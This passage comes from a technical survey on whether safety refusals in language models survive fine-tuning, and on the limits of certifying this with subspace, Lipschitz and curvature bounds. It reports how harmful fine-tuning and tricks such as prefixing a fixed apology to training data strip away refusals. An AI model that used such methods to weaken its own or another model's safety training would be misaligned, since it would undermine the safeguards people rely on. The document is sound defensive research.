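More recent claims concern safety gradients, the gradients from training on refusals. Zhang and colleagues report that these are low-rank, while gradients for useful tasks spread over many more dimensions. They also report that the two often point in conflicting directions, and that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction.

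*Safety at One Shot*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives figures for similar claims. The 20 largest singular values of a safety gradient held 86% of its energy in Llama-2 7B and 92 to 95% in three other models, but a short example cannot produce a high-rank gradient anyway. The comparison between the gradient from one example and the average over 256 is more informative. Their subspaces overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, this measure rises automatically as the larger subspace fills more of the space, and the table of results includes no random baseline.

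Training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-3.1 8B's attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%, and training on one refusal then brought it down to zero. For Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 23.6% to 98.5%, then fell to 16.4%. A few directions are evidently enough to restore refusal. But a certificate needs directions that preserve refusal while other parts of the model change, and restoring refusal afterward does not show that such directions exist.

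*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tests whether conflict between gradients explains the damage. In one setting, avoiding training examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety reduced attack success after harmless fine-tuning from 83.0% to 54.2%. The conflict made the damage worse, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded without those examples.

*LSSF* claims that a model has a low-rank safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is separate from general abilities. This is the claim closest to what a certificate requires. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues build the subspace from a layer's outputs on 128 harmful requests that the original model refused. They train a copy of that model to comply with harmful requests and take the difference in weights between the original and the copy. They then add the part of this difference that lies in the subspace to a fine-tuned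 model's weights.

There is good evidence that safety behavior can be separated from instruction following. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks, which raised its refusal rate on one set of jailbreaks from 81% to 92% but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the projected part of that weight change to the original model, the refusal rate was again 92% and the instruction-following score was 81.9.

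The researchers infer stability only indirectly, from the success of their repairs. After fine-tuning on a news-classification task, apparently with some harmful examples mixed in, Llama-3.1 8B refused only 4% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The repair raised the refusal rate to 100% and lowered classification accuracy by only one percentage point. But a strong push toward refusal could work even if fine-tuning had rotated the model's safety subspace. Principal angles between the subspaces before and after fine-tuning would have measured that rotation directly.

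If the subspace really was stable, then showing that a subspace is stable isn't enough to certify safety behavior, because the model still lost nearly all its refusals. *LSSF* attributes the loss to the weights drifting along the safety directions, which moves the model within the subspace without rotating the subspace itself.

### Projecting updates onto and away from the subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the leading directions of the alignment change D, the difference between an aligned model and its base model, are specially connected to safety. They fine-tuned each of five Llama and Qwen models, with one to seven billion parameters, on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update inside the leading k directions of D. As a control, they instead kept the part inside k randomly chosen singular directions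 of D or k directions derived from a random matrix.

The share of the update's energy inside the subspace grew in proportion to k for both useful and harmful updates, and for both leading and random directions. Harmful updates therefore did not show the concentration one would expect if alignment training had marked out a safety subspace.

The effects on behavior did differ. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions, either the leading ones or a random selection of D's singular directions. Accuracy is measured on grade-school mathematics after useful fine-tuning, and harmfulness is the 1-to-5 score after harmful fine-tuning. The arrows run from the aligned model to the fully fine-tuned one.

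| Model | Accuracy | Leading quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness | Leading quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
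| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify both usefulness and harmfulness, so they reflect general sensitivity rather than safety. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the other three, the accuracy difference between leading and random directions is only one percentage point at this cut-off, which is within the sampling error of a test with 1,319 questions. The harmfulness difference is larger. In Llama-2 7B, the leading quarter reproduced 36% of the increase in harmfulness, while the random quarter reproduced only 10%. The leading directions of D may therefore be somewhat more closely connected to safety in that model than Ponkshe and colleagues conclude.

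But the leading directions account for little of the harm when the subspace is small. Keeping the leading 1% of directions, about 40 in a 4,096-dimensional matrix, raised Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score only from 1.74 to 1.81.

In the test most relevant to a certificate, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Full training raised accuracy from 0.47 to 0.60 and harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16. The researchers then removed the part of the update inside the leading subspace. Accuracy and harmfulness both fell gradually as they removed more directions. If the subspace were sufficient for safety, harmfulness should have returned to its original level, and if it were also exclusive to safety, accuracy should have stayed high. Removing leading directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at about the same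 rate either way.

The pattern held when the researchers projected one layer at a time and when they used a different method of safety training. Scores on a broad knowledge test stayed at 61 to 62% for Qwen2.5 1.5B throughout, so the pattern was not a side effect of breaking the models.

Even if the leading directions of D aren't specific to safety, some other subspace might be. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the leading subspaces of the useful update, the harmful update and D itself. They measured overlap by the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Harmful fine-tuning undoes what alignment did, so if there were a shared safety subspace, the harmful update and D should overlap most. All pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would, but that pair did not have the largest overlap in any layer of any model.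 In the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates tended to overlap most.

A similar pattern appeared in activations from 5,000 prompts in each of three datasets. The subspaces for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the subspace for mathematics problems.

### How far do the findings conflict?

Ponkshe and colleagues consider their results compatible with activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding or erasing directions in its activations, as Arditi and colleagues did. They say steering shows that refusal in a particular model is very sensitive to certain directions at certain layers, but not that those directions are specific to safety or keep their role after fine-tuning. They object to the stronger assumption, on which several defenses rely, that a stable subspace encodes only safety.

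Their overlap measurements could not have ruled out a refusal direction. Suppose the activations on harmful prompts span 100 dimensions, those on harmless prompts also span 100, and the two subspaces share 99. The overlap is 0.99, but the one unshared direction in each may still separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly.

Activation directions and weight differences are also different objects. Refusal may depend on a single direction in the activations even though many different weight changes can affect it. In Llama-2 7B, two matrices in each of the 32 layers write to the residual stream, one with 4,096 inputs and the other with 11,008. Keeping their output along that direction, r̂, the same for every input requires fixing r̂ᵀW for each matrix W, or about 483,000 numbers in total. Even then, changes elsewhere could alter the inputs to those matrices, or later layers could respond differently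 to the same activation.

*LSSF* reports that safety separates cleanly from general abilities, while Ponkshe and colleagues find no such separation. Part of this disagreement comes from what they tested. *LSSF* selects directions from the model's outputs when it refuses, and tests whether adding a safety change along them harms other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues select directions from D and test whether the harmful part of an update lies mainly inside them. Perhaps one can add safety along a few directions with little harm to other abilities, while fine-tuning can damage safety along many.

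Safety deteriorated in both the freezing experiment by Wei and colleagues and the removal experiment by Ponkshe and colleagues, even though each left a candidate region unchanged while changing the rest of the model. For a certificate, this shared result matters more than which group is right about separation.

If updates are small enough, every subspace is sufficient, even an empty one. Under greedy decoding, any refusal without exact ties survives a small enough change to the weights in any direction, so the limit on the size of the update provides all the protection. Singling out a subspace helps only if it allows larger updates outside it, and these experiments give no reason to expect that it does.

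## Can a bound on single layers be carried through the whole network?

Since no known subspace is enough to preserve refusal, a certificate has to limit the size of the whole update. The change in a single layer's output is easy to bound, because on an input x it is at most ‖ΔW‖‖x‖. But the next layer receives an altered input and adds a change of its own. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) derives a single-layer bound for edits meant to make a model resist harmful instructions, but it holds the layer's inputs fixed and notes that the bound guarantees nothing about how the edited model behaves.

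### The layer-by-layer bound

The standard way to follow an update through a network comes from Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. They wanted to explain why networks perform well on data outside their training set. They consider a plain feed-forward network with N layers,

f(x) = W_N φ(W_{N−1} φ(… φ(W₁x))),

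where φ is the ReLU activation, which replaces every negative entry with zero. A function is L-Lipschitz if it multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most L, and the smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. For a matrix, this is the operator norm. The proof uses only two facts about φ: it is 1-Lipschitz, and it maps zero to zero.

Let hᵢ be the output of layer i in the original network, hᵢ′ the same output after fine-tuning, and dᵢ the distance between them. Then

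hᵢ₊₁′ − hᵢ₊₁ = (Wᵢ₊₁ + ΔWᵢ₊₁)(φ(hᵢ′) − φ(hᵢ)) + ΔWᵢ₊₁φ(hᵢ),

and therefore

dᵢ₊₁ ≤ (‖Wᵢ₊₁‖ + ‖ΔWᵢ₊₁‖)dᵢ + ‖ΔWᵢ₊₁‖‖hᵢ‖.

The first term is the old error, which the layer can stretch. The second is the new error from the layer's own update. Its size depends on ‖hᵢ‖, which is at most ‖x‖ times the norms of the first i matrices. Now suppose that ‖ΔWᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Wᵢ‖/N in every layer. Each layer then multiplies the old error by at most (1 + 1/N)‖Wᵢ‖, and since (1 + 1/N)^N is always below e, induction over the layers gives

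‖f′(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ e · ‖x‖ · ∏‖Wᵢ‖ · Σ ‖ΔWᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖.

The condition on the update size is needed only to keep the first factor below e. In general, that factor is the product of 1 + ‖ΔWᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖ over all layers. If each of 32 layers had the LoRA update from the illustrative layer above, with norm 5 against a matrix of norm 10, the factor would be 1.5³², or about 430,000.

Suppose a network has 32 layers, each with a weight matrix of norm 2, and each matrix's update has a thousandth of that matrix's norm. The condition holds because 0.001 is less than 1/32. The relative update sizes sum to 0.032, and the product of the matrix norms is 2³², about 4.3 billion. With the bound's factor of e included, the bound on the change in output is 3.7 × 10⁸ times the length of the input. If every matrix had norm 1, it would be 0.087 times that length.

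No proof that used only the norms could give a much tighter bound. If every matrix is twice the identity and every update is 0.002 times the identity, a non-negative input grows by a factor of 2³² before fine-tuning and 2.002³² after, so the outputs differ by 1.4 × 10⁸ times the input's length. But the scores in that network are in the billions, so the change is only about 3%. The bound is useless when the product of the norms is huge but the actual scores are not.

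### Why worst cases multiply when real errors often don't

An error grows by the full product of the layers' operator norms only if it leaves every layer in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, which is rare. A large square matrix of independent Gaussian entries, scaled to an operator norm of 2, stretches a typical vector by a factor of about 1. A typical error therefore stays roughly the same size after passing through 32 such matrices.

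Layers can also undo each other's stretching. Suppose the 32 matrices alternate between diagonal entries (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). Each has norm 2, but each consecutive pair multiplies to the identity, so non-negative inputs pass through unchanged. With the same relative updates of 0.001, the output of each pair differs from its input by at most 0.8% of the input's length, and the output of all 16 pairs together differs by at most 14%. The general bound is more than two billion times larger because it multiplies the matrices' separate norms instead of taking the norm of their product.

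Measurements in language models show limited growth too. *Chaos in reason* (2026) slightly changed the vector for one input token and followed the disturbance through the layers. The disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level in the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. Its size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial change. The experiment disturbed an input rather than the weights, but errors from a weight update travel through the same later layers.

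Turning such observations into a proof is hard even for tiny transformers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer models to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They then tried to prove how accurate the models were without running every possible input. In each model, a product of four matrices decides how strongly the last token attends to the others, and a single direction dominates that product. The researchers wanted to ignore the rest, so they had to bound how much it could favor one token over another. Across the models, the results were:

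| Method | Bound on the leftover difference |
|---|---|
| Exact value | 2.0 |
| Multiply the four matrices, then take the operator norm | 11.8 |
| Multiply the four operator norms | 46.8 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,670 |

The leftover matrices looked like noise, and Gross and colleagues found no way to explain why the errors from them don't reinforce each other except by multiplying the matrices out. Running all 16.8 million inputs showed an average accuracy of 99.9%. A proof that needed less computation but still multiplied out the matrices guaranteed 95%, while one that didn't multiply them out for the attention scores guaranteed only 32%. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short explanation exists for why such errors stay small. Their models had one layer, no feed-forward part and no normalization.

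Typical behavior isn't enough for a certificate. An attacker who chooses the update can look for directions that later layers amplify, and ordinary training also selects directions by their effect on the output.

### What transformers add

A transformer block adds its result to its input through a residual connection. If the added part g is L-Lipschitz, then x + g(x) can multiply distances by up to 1 + L. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that distances can double even when g is 1-Lipschitz, because g might be the identity. A 32-layer transformer has 64 residual connections, one around each attention part and one around each feed-forward part. Across all 64, the bound grows by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, if L = 1, and by a factor of about 23 if L = 0.05.

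A designer can force the second situation by multiplying each block's contribution by β/K, where K is the number of blocks. The growth is then at most (1 + Cβ/K)^K, where C is a constant that does not depend on depth, so it stays below e^(Cβ) for any depth. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) contains a proof of this kind. Someone certifying an existing model cannot add this scaling and has to work with the blocks as they are.

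*BlockCert* (2025) tries to carry a bound on single blocks through the whole network. The researchers extract a replacement for each transformer block and measure how far its output is from the original's. If replacement i errs by at most εᵢ, the total error is at most the sum of all εᵢ, each multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of the later blocks. They checked this theorem in the proof assistant Lean. If every constant is at most 1, the total error is at most the sum of the εᵢ, but the researchers cannot prove that real blocks meet this condition, so they assume it.

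Normalization makes the analysis easier by bounding the length of a layer's input, but it can also magnify errors. The common variant RMSNorm rescales each activation vector to length √d, where d is its dimension, and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first. The bounded length helps with the gated feed-forward layers described earlier, which multiply two functions of the same input and so have no Lipschitz constant that holds for inputs of every size. Errors grow when the vector being normalized is short. According to a lemma in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), if two vectors differ by ε, their LayerNorm outputs differ by at most ε divided by the smaller of their standard deviations, so an error can grow a hundredfold when that standard deviation is 0.01.

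If the last normalization limits the final activation vector to length R, updates to earlier layers cannot move the score vector by more than 2R‖W_head‖, where W_head is the matrix that turns activations into scores. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) includes this bound. For d = 4,096 and gains of 1, R is 64, so the bound is 128‖W_head‖ regardless of depth. A transformer with a modest W_head therefore can't produce a change of 10⁸. But the bound allows the final vector to reverse direction completely, so it is far too loose to guarantee that a refusal survives fine-tuning.

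That paper's perturbation bounds cover models that send each token to a few of many parallel expert networks. The choice of experts is discontinuous because an arbitrarily small change can send a token to a different expert when two are nearly tied. A proof for such a model therefore needs a margin at every routing decision as well as at the output.

### Attention has no global constant

For each token, attention computes a score for every token available to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the standard form, which uses dot products as scores, has no Lipschitz constant valid for all inputs.

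An example with three one-dimensional tokens shows why. Let their values be 0, M and −M, and let the score between two tokens be the product of their values. The first token gives every token a score of zero, so it averages them equally and outputs 0. If its value rises slightly, its attention shifts toward M. At that point, the derivative of its output with respect to its value is 1/3 plus the variance of the three values, 2M²/3. The sum is 67 for M = 10 and 6,667 for M = 100. When M = 100, raising the first token from 0 to 0.05 moves its output from 0 to about 99.

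Kim and colleagues proposed a different form of attention, based on distances, that does have a global constant. Current language models mostly use dot products, so a certificate for them has to rely on normalization to keep the inputs bounded. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out the consequences. Let V be the value matrix, and let A be the matrix that combines queries and keys, so that the score between tokens x and y is xᵀAy up to transposition. If n tokens all have length at most R, one head of the attention used in text generation has a Lipschitz constant of at most

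√3 ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n).

Castin and colleagues measured vectors of length roughly 15.5 in one BERT language model. With R = 15.5 and both norms equal to 1, the bound is about 4,200 for 100 tokens and 42,000 for 10,000. They also constructed inputs for which the constant does grow like √n. On text from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, the constant in BERT grew only like n^(1/4), though they tested at most 100 tokens. In the trained GPT-2 it could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer inputs also contained longer vectors.

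Updates to the query and key matrices are also a problem, because a change ΔA can shift an attention score by as much as R²‖ΔA‖. For R = 64, even ‖ΔA‖ = 0.001 allows a shift of 4.1, and if every score shifts by up to that much, an attention weight can change by a factor of about 3,600. In practice, two tokens rarely align with ΔA closely enough to produce the full shift, but a bound based only on norms must allow for it.

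### Training transformers with small constants

If a trained transformer's constant is too large, one could train a new transformer with a limit on the constant. Newhouse and colleagues started from the design in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024), which builds networks from modules with known sensitivity to changes in their inputs and weights. The two are linked because changing one layer's weights changes the next layer's input.

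Newhouse and colleagues removed normalization and divided attention scores by the dimension instead of its square root. They replaced each residual sum with a weighted average that gives the block's result a weight of one over the number of layers. After every training step, they also limited the norm of every weight matrix. They tested models with 145 million parameters on predicting the next token of internet text:

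| Model | Norm limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer, an earlier design | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

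Holding the bound to 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required four times as much data and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. A bound that large could certify only weight changes too small to store as single-precision numbers. On the much easier task of imitating Shakespeare, a three-layer model reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

The enormous bounds are probably very loose. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ exceeded 160, while the ordinary transformer had one of 148,480. Dividing all the scores by a large number would shrink the bound, but it would shrink the margins by the same factor, so it would not help with certification.

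Later work has made the most progress on image classifiers. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales certified image classifiers to billions of parameters, but leaves out attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies which functions a transformer can still represent when its Lipschitz constant is bounded. Certificates for image classifiers cover changes to the input. A developer who wanted similar certificates for weight updates would have to train the base model with a bounded Lipschitz constant from the start.

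### From scores to tokens

If a proof bounds how far each score can move, greedy decoding picks the same token as long as that bound is less than half the margin, as in the opening section. If the proof instead bounds the Euclidean length of the whole vector of score changes, the bound can be slightly larger. It only has to be less than the margin divided by √2, because the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 times that length. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching theorem for changes to the input, where the certified radius is the margin divided by the product of √2 and the Lipschitz constant.

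For the network with 32 layers of norm 2, an input of length 1 and a margin of 2, the layer-by-layer bound certifies relative updates up to 3.8 × 10⁻¹². Rounding a weight to bfloat16, a common 16-bit storage format, can change it by 0.4%, about a billion times that limit.

The ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant sometimes gives a more useful bound. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) uses it to compute a lower bound on the weight change needed to alter a network's output, and compares that bound with changes that did alter the output. No successful change was smaller than the bound, and the successful changes were much closer to it than the worst-case growth with depth would suggest.

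The margin condition has to hold at every token of an answer. If the margins along a refusal are 9, 6, 0.2 and 7, a bound that applies to all four tokens must limit every score change to less than 0.1, half the smallest margin. Both models start from the same prompt, and as long as they produce the same tokens, they have the same input at each step and the bound still applies. Once their tokens differ, their inputs differ too, and a comparison on the original answer no longer covers them.

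The margin of 0.2 might separate "help" from "assist", and switching between those words would be harmless. A certificate could accept either word and use the margin between the higher-scoring of the two and the best token outside the pair. But each accepted word starts a different continuation that needs its own check. Two acceptable words at each of 20 positions produce about a million continuations.

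### Early tokens and sampling

Refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Llama and Gemma models before and after safety training and found that the training changed the probabilities of the first few tokens far more than those of later ones. Even models without safety training looked safer when their answers began with a ready-made refusal. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), the first refusal token usually appears within the first 20 tokens.

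Fine-tuning can damage these openings. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), models trained to do tasks on websites became less likely to start with a refusal and carried out harmful tasks. When the researchers began a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's answers with "I can't", it refused every harmful task in one of their benchmarks.

A certificate that covered only the opening would need few tokens to keep their place, but it would miss a model that opens with a refusal and then complies. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) added a fixed apology to the start of the harmful prompts and answers mixed into otherwise harmless training data. Ordinary fine-tuning damaged safety about as much as it did without the apology. With the apology, the model scored 96, 58 and 95 on three tests where lower is safer. So the rest of the answer also needs some guarantee, perhaps a weaker one.

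When a model samples its next token, a certificate has to bound the token probabilities instead of the choice of token. Softmax is the function that turns scores into these probabilities. The result in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) implies that if no score moves by more than ε, each probability moves by at most ε/2 at temperature 1. This bound is too coarse for rare failures. With ε = 0.01, it allows a shift of 0.5 percentage points at a single token, while a model that complies with a harmful request once in a thousand tries has a total failure probability of only 0.1%.

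The bound on ratios from the opening section is better here. It limits the growth in each token's probability to a factor of e^(2ε), so the probability of any set of 20-token openings grows by a factor of at most e^(40ε), or 1.5 for ε = 0.01. If the original model starts without a refusal 0.1% of the time, the fine-tuned one does so at most 0.15% of the time. For whole answers of 200 tokens, the factor is 55 and the limit is 5.5%. With sampling, the bound on the scores has to hold after every text the model might produce, whereas greedy decoding needs it only along one answer.

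### Linearizing the network

The product bound ignores nearly everything about the prompt and the trained weights. A linear approximation uses both. For one prompt and one token, the gradient of a score with respect to the weights measures how fast the score changes in each direction, including all the cancellations between layers. If u is the whole update written as one vector, then

|change in score| ≤ ‖gradient‖ · ‖u‖ + (H/2)‖u‖²,

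where H limits the second derivatives, or curvature, everywhere on the line between the old and the new weights. *FragileFlow* (2026) gives this as an alternative to multiplying layer norms, which its researchers describe as explicit but conservative.

Suppose every score has a gradient of length at most 5, H is 1,000 and the margin is 2, so each score must move by less than 1. The first term alone would allow updates up to length 0.2. Including the second term lowers the limit to 0.04, because at length 0.2 the second term is 20 while the first is only 1.

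Leaving out the second term can cause an error much larger than a factor of five. Suppose a score equals 100ab for two weights a and b that both start at zero. The gradient is zero at that point, so the linear term predicts no change, however large the update. But raising both weights to 0.1 changes the score by 1. Springer and colleagues argue that curvature can steer ordinary training toward changes that a first-order analysis at the starting point misses.

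H has to bound the second derivatives along the whole line, so measuring the curvature at the original weights is not enough, because it may be larger elsewhere. To cover every update within a radius, H has to hold throughout that region, which requires bounding second derivatives through all the layers. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* calculates such a bound for updates to the down-projections of a transformer reading a fixed text. The resulting constants can become uninformative when the weights are large, the text is long or there are many layers, for much the same reason that the product of norms can.

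Even so, a large constant does less harm in the second term, because it multiplies the square of the update's length. If the best provable H is 10¹⁰ and the rest of the example stays the same, the certified radius is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, whereas a first-order constant of 10¹⁰ would give 10⁻¹⁰. Linearizing therefore helps most when the gradient is moderate and the update is very small. Reaching the radius of 0.04 in the first example would require proving that H is at most 1,000. Interval methods, which track a range of possible values for each activation, can also tighten such estimates.

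## Does an update that starts out harmless stay harmless during training?

Second derivatives are hard to bound across a whole network, so a developer might instead compute the first fine-tuning gradient and check whether it avoids the weight directions to which refusal is most sensitive. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, by Springer and colleagues, argues that this check is falsely reassuring because the gradient turns during training and can later push the model into those directions. The paper uses the Davis–Kahan theorem to argue that safety will fail rather than survive. The effect can happen, but the proof has gaps, and its main result is false as stated.

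### Why a random update looks safe

Springer and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability a model assigns to an ideal, aligned model's answers. They assume the original model matches this ideal exactly, so the safety loss is the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of answers. For a small update Δθ, this is approximately ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher matrix at the original weights. A step of length s along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ therefore causes a safety loss of about ½λs². The d leading eigenvectors span the sensitivity subspace, M.

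A random update of length s in n dimensions raises the loss, on average, by s²/(2n) times the sum of the eigenvalues. Suppose a matrix has 16.8 million weights, and 100 directions have eigenvalue λ while the rest have zero. A random update then raises the loss by about 0.000003λs², which is 168,000 times less than an equally long step inside M, so fine-tuning that moved weights at random would almost never weaken refusals.

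Training doesn't move weights at random. In addition, Springer and colleagues point out that F changes as the weights move, so the sensitive directions at the end of training may differ from those at the start.

### How curvature can bend the path

Their analysis follows gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, in which the weights move with velocity −g, where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. As the weights move, the gradient changes too. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, g changes at the rate −Hg, so the weights accelerate by Hg. After a short time t,

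Δθ = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + O(t³),

where O(t³) stands for a remainder no larger than a constant times t³. Even if g has no component inside M, Hg may have one.

The Alignment Instability Condition collects what the argument needs at the starting point, with P as the projection onto M:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d leading eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and the others sum to at most ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: the part of g inside M has length at most ε.
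3. Curvature coupling: ‖F^½PHg‖ is at least γ, so the acceleration has a substantial part inside M. The factor F^½ weights each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how an update that starts out harmless can later damage safety. Both weights start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −a + ab. Its gradient is (−1 + b, a), which is (−1, 0) at the start, so training at first changes only a. As a grows, the gradient's second component grows with it, and training starts to change b too. After a short training time t, a ≈ t and b ≈ −t²/2. If refusal depends only on b, with Fisher eigenvalue λ, the safety loss is ½λb², or about λt⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

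Here γ = √λ, so the loss is also γ²t⁴/8. Springer and colleagues claim that the loss grows at this order in any model that meets the three conditions. They suggest this explains why refusals can seem intact for several training steps and then fail abruptly.

### Gaps in the proof

The proof combines two inequalities. For some constants C and C′,

safety loss ≥ ½‖F^½PΔθ‖² − C‖Δθ‖³,

‖F^½PΔθ‖ ≥ γt²/2 − √λ₁ εt − C′t³,

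where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of F. Squaring the leading term of the second inequality gives the quartic growth. But the weights move a distance of about ‖g‖t, so the first inequality subtracts C‖g‖³t³, and at small t a cubic term exceeds a quartic one. If both coefficients are equal, the subtracted term is 100 times larger at t = 0.01. Even with ε = 0, the lower bound becomes positive only after about t = 8C‖g‖³/γ², and nothing in the proof ensures that the small-t approximations still hold by then.

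More careful bookkeeping can't close this gap, as a change to the two-weight example shows. Keep the fine-tuning loss, but let refusal depend on

z = b + (a² − b²)/2.

At the starting point, z responds to b and not to a, just as before. So F, g, H and γ are all unchanged, and the three conditions still hold. Under gradient flow, a changes at the rate 1 − b and b at the rate −a. The rate of change of z is therefore

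−a(1 − b) + a(1 − b) = 0.

Refusal stays exactly the same no matter how long training lasts. The gradient turns toward the original sensitive direction, but the sensitive direction also turns, and the two remain perpendicular.

Springer and colleagues use the Davis–Kahan theorem to bound this rotation. If F changes by at most L per unit of movement in the weights, and Λ is the gap between its d-th and next eigenvalues, the projection onto the sensitivity subspace changes by at most 2L‖Δθ‖/Λ. They describe the resulting corrections as constant factors and lower-order terms, but the correction is of the same order as the drift it corrects, γt²/2. The rotation grows like t and multiplies a displacement that also grows like t, so the correction is ρt² for some constant ρ.

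The paper's appendix adds the condition γ > ρ to deal with this, although its inequality requires γ > 2ρ. The second version of the example violates both inequalities. Because ρ has Λ in its denominator, a small spectral gap makes ρ large and the condition hard to meet. Meeting the condition would still not remove the cubic remainder.

Two other errors are easier to fix. As printed, Proposition B.1 bounds ‖P(θ − θ*)‖, the part of the update inside M, where θ* denotes the original weights. This would imply that if F never changed, no update could have a component in M. The proof instead bounds ‖P(θ) − P(θ*)‖, the rotation of the subspace, and the later steps use this correct version. The main text also states the quartic law as λγ²t⁴, while the proof gives γ²t⁴, because γ already includes the eigenvalues.

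Part of the result still holds. If Fg = 0, moving along g has no first-order effect on the safety outputs. The cubic terms then cancel, because a KL divergence can't be negative, and the loss begins at order t⁴ or higher. But the coefficient of t⁴ also depends on how the model's log-probabilities curve along g. That curvature can add to the effect of the drift or cancel it, so the three conditions alone aren't enough to predict the damage. If Fg isn't zero, the loss initially grows like t², even without curvature.

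A more cautious abstract of the argument appeared in June 2026 in a listing for *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026), although that title is about adversarial attacks. The February paper called degradation inevitable, while this abstract presents conditions under which protection based on the starting point "can fail". It still describes the three properties as sufficient to guarantee degradation and the quartic onset as proved. The second example contradicts both claims unless the definitions have changed. The abstract alone isn't enough to tell whether the researchers have repaired the proof.

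### Real training is not gradient flow

The drift theorem applies to short, unconstrained gradient flow. Language models are usually fine-tuned with an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by the same amount, regardless of the size of its gradient. If the gradient is (−1, 0.001), the step is roughly (η, −η) for a learning rate η. A gradient with almost no component along the sensitive direction can therefore produce an update with a large one, so showing that the initial gradient is orthogonal to that direction doesn't establish that the update is.

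Constraints on training matter too. Suppose a developer freezes b because refusal is sensitive to it at the start. In both versions of the example, a then simply grows like t. These are the approximate safety losses:

| Refusal depends on | Ordinary gradient flow | b frozen |
|---|---|---|
| b | λt⁴/8 | 0 |
| b + (a² − b²)/2 | 0 | λt⁴/8 |

Freezing b fully protects refusal in the first model. In the second, changes in b had kept refusal intact, so freezing b damages refusal.

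Springer and colleagues argue that a defense that projects updates away from sensitive directions works only temporarily unless it keeps recomputing those directions. Their drift theorem doesn't prove this, because projecting every step prevents the weights from moving inside the original M at all. The second row of the table does support their conclusion, because the sensitive directions themselves change.

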